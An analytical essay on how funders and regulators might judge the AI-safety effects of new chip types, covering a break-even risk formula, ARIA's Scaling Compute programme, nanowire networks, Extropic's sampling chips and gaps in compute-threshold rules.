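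An energy alone also doesn't determine a probability. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, Canberra's energy of 1 meant a probability of 71 per cent. If there were a hundred rival answers with an energy of 2 each, Canberra's energy would still be 1, but its probability would be under 3 per cent. Getting a confidence level from an energy therefore requires either an estimate of the partition function or a separate calibration against known answers. A transformer gives a probability for each token directly, but it is hard to calculate confidence in a claim from these, because the same claim can be worded in many ways.

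The comparison should also vary how long the energy-based model searches. If violations keep falling as the search gets longer, the model's energy is a good guide to what people want. If the energy keeps falling while an independent checker finds more violations, the search is exploiting the network's errors, and faster chips would make that model more dangerous because they allow longer searches.

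## How the safety effects of a hardware proposal are assessed

Researchers can properly compare the safety of energy-based models and transformers only once similarly capable versions of both exist. Governments and investors have to decide years earlier which chips to fund, with little evidence about what customers will run on them.

### Judging a technology before people use it

According to Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, steering technology by its timing requires people to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. *Differential technology development* describes the approach as a way of generating options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea but keeps both conditions.

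*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that when a society understands a technology well, it often can't control it. The historian of science David Collingridge described this dilemma. People can still change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is hard to change. Sampling chips are at the early stage, so a funder could still redirect them, but nobody knows which models they will mostly run.

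In a related chapter, also called *Differential technology development*, team member Anders Sandberg describes how badly experts can misjudge a technology. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation of it to help design the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell, for example, that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. General-purpose technologies, which include most chips, are the hardest to judge.

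Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call the same technology "obviously" protective and "obviously" dangerous. Brain–computer interfaces, for example, might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence what people think. He expects their effect to depend on design choices, such as who owns the devices and how centralised they are. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side. He worries that funders who rely on labels like "protective" and "dangerous" could cause more problems than they solve.

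There is little reason to expect the best-selling AI chip to favour the safest architecture. Nielsen points out that markets make products safer when the customer bears an immediate and obvious risk. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. A company that buys AI chips pays for the chips and their electricity, but most of the harm from an uncontrollable AI would fall on everyone else.

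Sandberg also lists conditions under which a technical fix for a social problem tends to work. It should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and it should improve a technology that already exists. The code locks that American engineers added to nuclear weapons in the 1960s act directly, although Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros. A sampling chip acts on AI safety much less directly, because the chip has to work, developers have to adopt it and use it for energy-based models, and those models have to be safer.

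### Five questions in order

These criteria suggest five questions to ask about a proposal to fund or speed up a kind of chip.

1. *Is the advance selective?* The chip has to help the supposedly safer architecture more than its rivals, even after developers have adapted the rivals to it.
2. *Is the favoured architecture safer?* The comparison should be between models of similar ability.
3. *How much sooner does powerful AI arrive?* Even a selective chip may speed up AI in general.
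4. *Would it happen anyway?* A funder is responsible only for the difference its money makes.
5. *Does it escape rules written in counts of operations?* If so, it could weaken regulation of every architecture.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, there is no safety case for promoting the chip, but the other questions still matter to anyone deciding whether to oppose it.

The number of possible funders affects the fourth answer. If ten funders independently consider a harmful proposal, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is about 65 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and adds that it becomes a blessing when a project is beneficial, because one funder who sees its value is enough to fund it. When the effects of hardware are unclear, funders therefore have a reason to share their assessments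 before they commit money.

### A break-even test

The first three questions can go into a simple calculation. Let q be the chance that the first powerful AI uses the safer architecture. The overall risk of catastrophe is then

risk = q × (risk with the safer architecture) + (1 − q) × (risk with its rival)

If a proposal raises q by s, and d is the difference between the two risks, the overall risk falls by s·d. If the proposal also brings powerful AI forward by t years, and each year of lost preparation adds r to the risk, the overall risk rises by t·r. The proposal makes people safer only if

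s·d > t·r

With the invented values s = 0.02, d = 0.10, t = 0.25 and r = 0.01, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020 and the harm is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The proposal narrowly fails because it raises the chance of catastrophe by about one in 2,000. A modest change in any one of the four values would reverse the result.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The proposal helps if it is |
|---|---|---|
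| s, shift towards the safer architecture | 2 percentage points | above 2.5 points |
| d, difference in risk | 10 percentage points | above 12.5 points |
| t, time by which AI comes sooner | 3 months | below 2.4 months |
| r, risk added per year lost | 1 percentage point | below 0.8 points |

Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 25 per cent, so the test can't settle a close case. It is more useful in a rearranged form:

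s/t > r/d

The left side depends on the hardware and the right side on beliefs about AI risk, so people who disagree about one side can still discuss the other. In the example, r/d is 0.1, so a proposal has to make the safer architecture 10 percentage points more likely for each year it brings AI forward. The proposal in the example falls short because it adds only 8 percentage points per year.

The rearranged form also shows that the chip's chance of working does not affect whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Suppose that chance is 50 per cent. If the chip works, leading developers have a 20 per cent chance of adopting it, and those who adopt it have a 20 per cent chance of switching to the safer architecture as a result. Multiplying these gives s = 0.02. If a working chip brings AI forward by six months on average, t is half of that, or 0.25 years. The chance that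 the chip works is a factor in both s and t, so it cancels. Someone who put it at 5 per cent would expect a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and would therefore reach the same verdict.

The fourth question works in a similar way if another company would have built the same chip anyway, because s and t then shrink together. But s and t can change separately when a government has already decided to subsidise AI hardware and only has to choose which kind. Moving money from faster GPUs to a more selective chip might then raise s without raising t. Such a proposal passes easily, provided the favoured architecture is safer.

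In the earlier example based on Bostrom's argument, r depends on how high other dangers are. When they are low, its net value is 0.4 percentage points, so the harm falls to 0.0010 and the proposal passes. When they are high, r is negative and bringing AI forward is itself a benefit.

The estimate of d is the least well supported, because there is still no direct safety comparison to base it on. Suppose energy-based models are equally likely to be 20 points safer or 10 points more dangerous. On average they are 5 points safer, so with the same s and t the expected benefit is only 0.0010, and the proposal has an expected loss of 0.0025 − 0.0010 = 0.0015. If researchers could find out first which case is true, the funder would drop the proposal in the bad case and gain 0.0040 − 0.0025 = 0.0015 in the good one. Since the good case has a 50% chance, the expected gain would be 0.00075, ignoring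 the cost of the research. A funder who wants safer AI should therefore usually pay for the comparison before funding the chip.

### What the test leaves out

The test counts only catastrophe, although faster AI could also make people healthier and richer. Clancy, in *When Technology Goes Bad*, describes a thought experiment by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises growth in income per person from 2 to 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. After ten years, people would be about 2.1 times as rich as they would have been without AI if they survived, but there would be nearly a 10 per cent chance that everyone had died. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If its value falls very quickly, Jones finds that people eventually become rich enough to prefer stopping growth to risking what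 they have.

The test also treats d and r as fixed, but both can change. A chip can change d because cheap computing lets an energy-based model search harder and find more errors in its learned energy. The value of r can change because a year of preparation may be worth more when researchers have advanced models to study than it is now.

The formula does not cover the fifth question. If a chip has a 10 per cent chance of defeating a regulation that reduces the risk by 1 percentage point, that adds 0.0010 to the harm, and the example fails by 0.0015 instead of 0.0005.

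Passing the test shows only that a proposal is better than doing nothing, and the money for it could be spent in other ways. Sandberg writes that the most plausible way to avoid the risks of very powerful AI is to develop techniques that make it safe. Such research can also speed up AI, but it addresses the problem more directly than a chip does.

### ARIA's programme for cheaper computing

ARIA, the British agency that helped fund Normal Computing's CN101 chip, runs a programme called Scaling Compute, which aims to cut the cost of AI hardware to a thousandth of today's. *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, by the programme's director (Bramhavar, 2023), lists three mathematical operations that new devices might do more cheaply.

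- *Matrix multiplication.* The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and currents add up where wires meet. A grid of resistors can therefore multiply a list of numbers by a matrix almost at once, though with limited precision.
- *Matrix inversion.* A circuit that settles into a low-energy state can give an approximate answer, as Normal's eight-cell board did.
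- *Monte Carlo sampling.* This is the random sampling that Extropic's chips do.

Of the operations that new hardware could make faster or cheaper, only sampling clearly favours models that search at random for low-energy answers. Bramhavar calls matrix multiplication the fundamental operation for all current AI accelerators, so hardware that does it more cheaply would mainly help transformers.

The programme also covers energy-based training, which is easy to confuse with energy-based models. In equilibrium propagation, one of the methods Bramhavar cites, a network receives an input and settles into a low-energy state. The trainer nudges the output towards the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each connection then changes according to how the joint activity of the two units at its ends differed between the two states. The energy helps to set the network's weights, and the method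 could in principle train many kinds of network. Bramhavar notes that such methods have not yet been shown to work at scale or on modern transformers. Success on transformers would help the programme but would not shift developers towards a different architecture.

ARIA changed the programme's focus after public feedback, workshops and talks with experts. Bramhavar had found that most research on AI hardware concerned running trained models, and he decided to focus on training them. He reasoned that AI's capabilities, and therefore much of its benefit to society, depend on how well people can train models. The programme also put more weight on economics and on simulating whole systems in software, so that teams could see how their component would affect the rest of the system.

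The move to training makes the third question more important because cheaper training lets laboratories build stronger models, while cheaper hardware for running models spreads existing abilities and allows longer searches. At the recent rate of growth, training compute increases a thousandfold in about five years. If ARIA's hardware brought AI forward by five years, it would have to raise a safer architecture's chance of passing the test by 50 percentage points, using the example's values of r and d.

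Five years is an upper limit, because laboratories also need data, staff and time for experiments. The hardware's advantage would also shrink to about 31-fold, or about two and a half years of normal growth, if it took ten years to arrive while ordinary chips doubled their computing per dollar every two years. Even then, the safer architecture would have to become about 24 percentage points more likely. A programme that spreads its money across optical multipliers, in-memory computing, brain-inspired circuits and probabilistic hardware is unlikely to cause so large a shift in one direction.

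On the fourth question, ARIA says it backs only work that is unlikely to succeed without its support. If its choices meet that standard, ARIA is responsible for most of its programmes' effects, good or bad.

Bramhavar also hopes to make AI hardware less dependent on the most advanced chip factories. That would benefit the economies of countries without such factories, but it would weaken one of the few practical ways to control AI hardware, which is to restrict sales of the advanced machines that print chips. A cheap chip from an older factory could be made without those machines. Nielsen gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on them. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and several people in the industry told Nielsen that the company's lead is very hard to copy.

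ARIA's programme thesis does not discuss how the proposed hardware would affect AI safety. Its list of open questions covers workloads, performance targets, benchmarks, costs and the size of awards. ARIA may have considered safety in other documents, but it asked the public to criticise the thesis and could easily have sought criticism on safety by adding it to the list.

### Nanowire networks

A forum post by Rager and Webster is one of the few attempts to assess the safety of a particular kind of hardware before it becomes useful. It concerns networks that form by themselves when researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. Electrical signals change the connections where the wires cross, which gives the network a short-term memory somewhat like a brain's. Researchers have used these networks for simple tasks such as recognising images, with ordinary software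 interpreting their output.

Nobody yet knows how to train such a network by controlling its connections directly. Rager and Webster expect the first practical versions to be trained using an external digital computer, which would find the best settings and then be disconnected. The network could then run on its own, perhaps faster and with less energy than a GPU.

The post is worried about both oversight and capability. A network whose structure nobody designed is hard to interpret, and cheap, efficient hardware could lead to more powerful AI. It names several developments that would increase the concern:

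- networks with long-term memory, which could support feedback loops during training
- reliable control over how the connections change
- desktop kits that let researchers, and later hobbyists, make the networks without a specialised factory.

This list is the most useful part of the assessment because outsiders can check each item. It partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma by specifying in advance which evidence should make people act. The kits matter most for regulation, because Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, and work better when it needs large, visible facilities.

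The answers to the five questions give no safety reason to speed up nanowire development. Nanowires' in-memory arithmetic could in principle help any neural network that multiplies matrices, and the post describes nanowires as harder to oversee, so d is probably negative. Because every nanowire network has a different arrangement of wires, a developer probably couldn't copy a trained model directly from one device to another. That would slow the spread of a dangerous model, but an inspector who had checked one device would also know less about the next.

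Rager and Webster recommend paying the researchers who already develop this hardware to work on its safety too. These researchers know the devices best, but a 97-page review of their field has only one paragraph on misaligned AI. However, the same knowledge helps with both safety and development. Rager and Webster write that understanding how the connections behave would help people interpret the networks, but they also call control of those connections the main obstacle to using the networks for AI. A funder could reduce this problem by first funding work with less commercial value, such as developing ways to record a network's internal state.

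### Extropic's letter of intent

In July 2026 Extropic reached a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The company publicly argues for sampling chips mainly on the grounds of energy use and new algorithms. Its founder, Verdon, sees most of what the test counts as harm from an earlier arrival as a benefit.

The first question already causes difficulty, because Extropic has designed transformer-like language models, called Z1T, for its Z1 chip. If most customers use the chip for such models, s will be close to zero, and the test fails for any positive t and r. If they use it for sampling-based models instead, the result depends on d, which nobody has measured.

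Public money may not bring powerful AI forward by much. Extropic has yet to measure the energy savings it claims, and Z1 is too limited to replace GPUs in training a leading model. Extropic had already finished designing Z1 when it announced the chip, so public money is more likely to affect how soon later chips appear in large numbers. A proposal with a small t and a small s can still fail the test, but the stakes are lower than for a programme that makes all training a thousand times cheaper.

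A letter of intent normally comes before a binding award, so the department has time to set conditions. It could require Extropic to publish a measured energy comparison between sampling-based and transformer-like models, and to report roughly what its customers run. This would cost little and would provide evidence on the first question, where there is none now. The department also administers US chip export controls, so it has its own reasons to want to know how much computing a sampling chip does.

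### Rules written in counts of operations

Several rules treat the number of operations used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it may be. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) lists the main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the standard kind of computer arithmetic. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, though the paper lists it as binding.

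Kashif and colleagues argue that thresholds based on counts of arithmetic operations will miss neuromorphic systems. The makers of these chips measure spikes (electrical pulses) or energy instead. Some of the chips also keep learning while in use, so their weights may change after an inspector approves them, and there is no separate training run whose operations a regulator could count.

The paper's main evidence doesn't support the claim about thresholds. That evidence is a test of NorthPole, an IBM chip that ran a language model with three billion parameters at about 42 tokens a second per watt, compared with 0.58 for Nvidia's H100. This made NorthPole about 73 times as efficient, although it was processing 28 requests together and the H100 only one. But the model was an ordinary transformer, which needs roughly six billion operations per token on either chip. NorthPole used less energy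 for each operation, but a rule that counts operations would still have counted them all. The test also involved running a model, while the European and American thresholds apply to training.

Sampling chips are a better example of the gap. Updating a p-bit on Z1 is a physical event that involves no floating-point arithmetic. An ordinary computer would need about 16 multiplications and 16 additions to combine the signals from the p-bit's 16 neighbours. Counting each update as 32 operations allows a rough comparison with H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

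| | 10,000 Z1 chips | 10,000 H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations | about 27 days | about 29 days |
| Power used by the chips | under 10 kilowatts | 7,000 kilowatts |
| Floating-point operations in the sampling or arithmetic itself | none | 10²⁵ |

The figures for Z1 use the company's specifications and leave out the digital chips it would need alongside it. In Extropic's language-model design, those chips account for about 97 per cent of the energy, which would raise the total to roughly 300 kilowatts. Equivalent arithmetic also doesn't guarantee an equally capable model, and nobody has trained a powerful model this way. Even so, the comparison shows that a strict count could miss a very large computation, as might inspectors looking for heavy electricity use.

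Article 51 of the EU's AI Act partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. But the Commission first has to know about the model, and the threshold is the clearest signal to developers that they must notify the Commission. An official conversion rate, such as 32 operations per p-bit update, would close much of the gap for sampling chips. But regulators would have to revise the rate for each new kind of device, and companies would dispute the figures.

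Kashif and colleagues propose two other measures. The first is the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. They report about 0.0025 millijoules for Intel's Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU. This measure would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system is. A very capable model on an efficient chip could use less energy per answer than a harmless one on an old GPU.

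The second measure is more promising for chips that learn in use:

weight-change ratio = number of weights changed in a period / total number of weights

Suppose a medical device has a million weights and normally changes about 200 of them a day, a ratio of 0.02 per cent. If the ratio suddenly rises to 5 per cent, the device has learned something new or somebody has tampered with it, and the operator can restrict it until an inspector has tested it again. The chip only has to report which weights changed, so the manufacturer can keep the weights' values secret. However, a change to a few important weights might change how the device behaves without raising the ratio much. The ratio also does not measure how capable the model already was, so regulators would still need to test what it can do.
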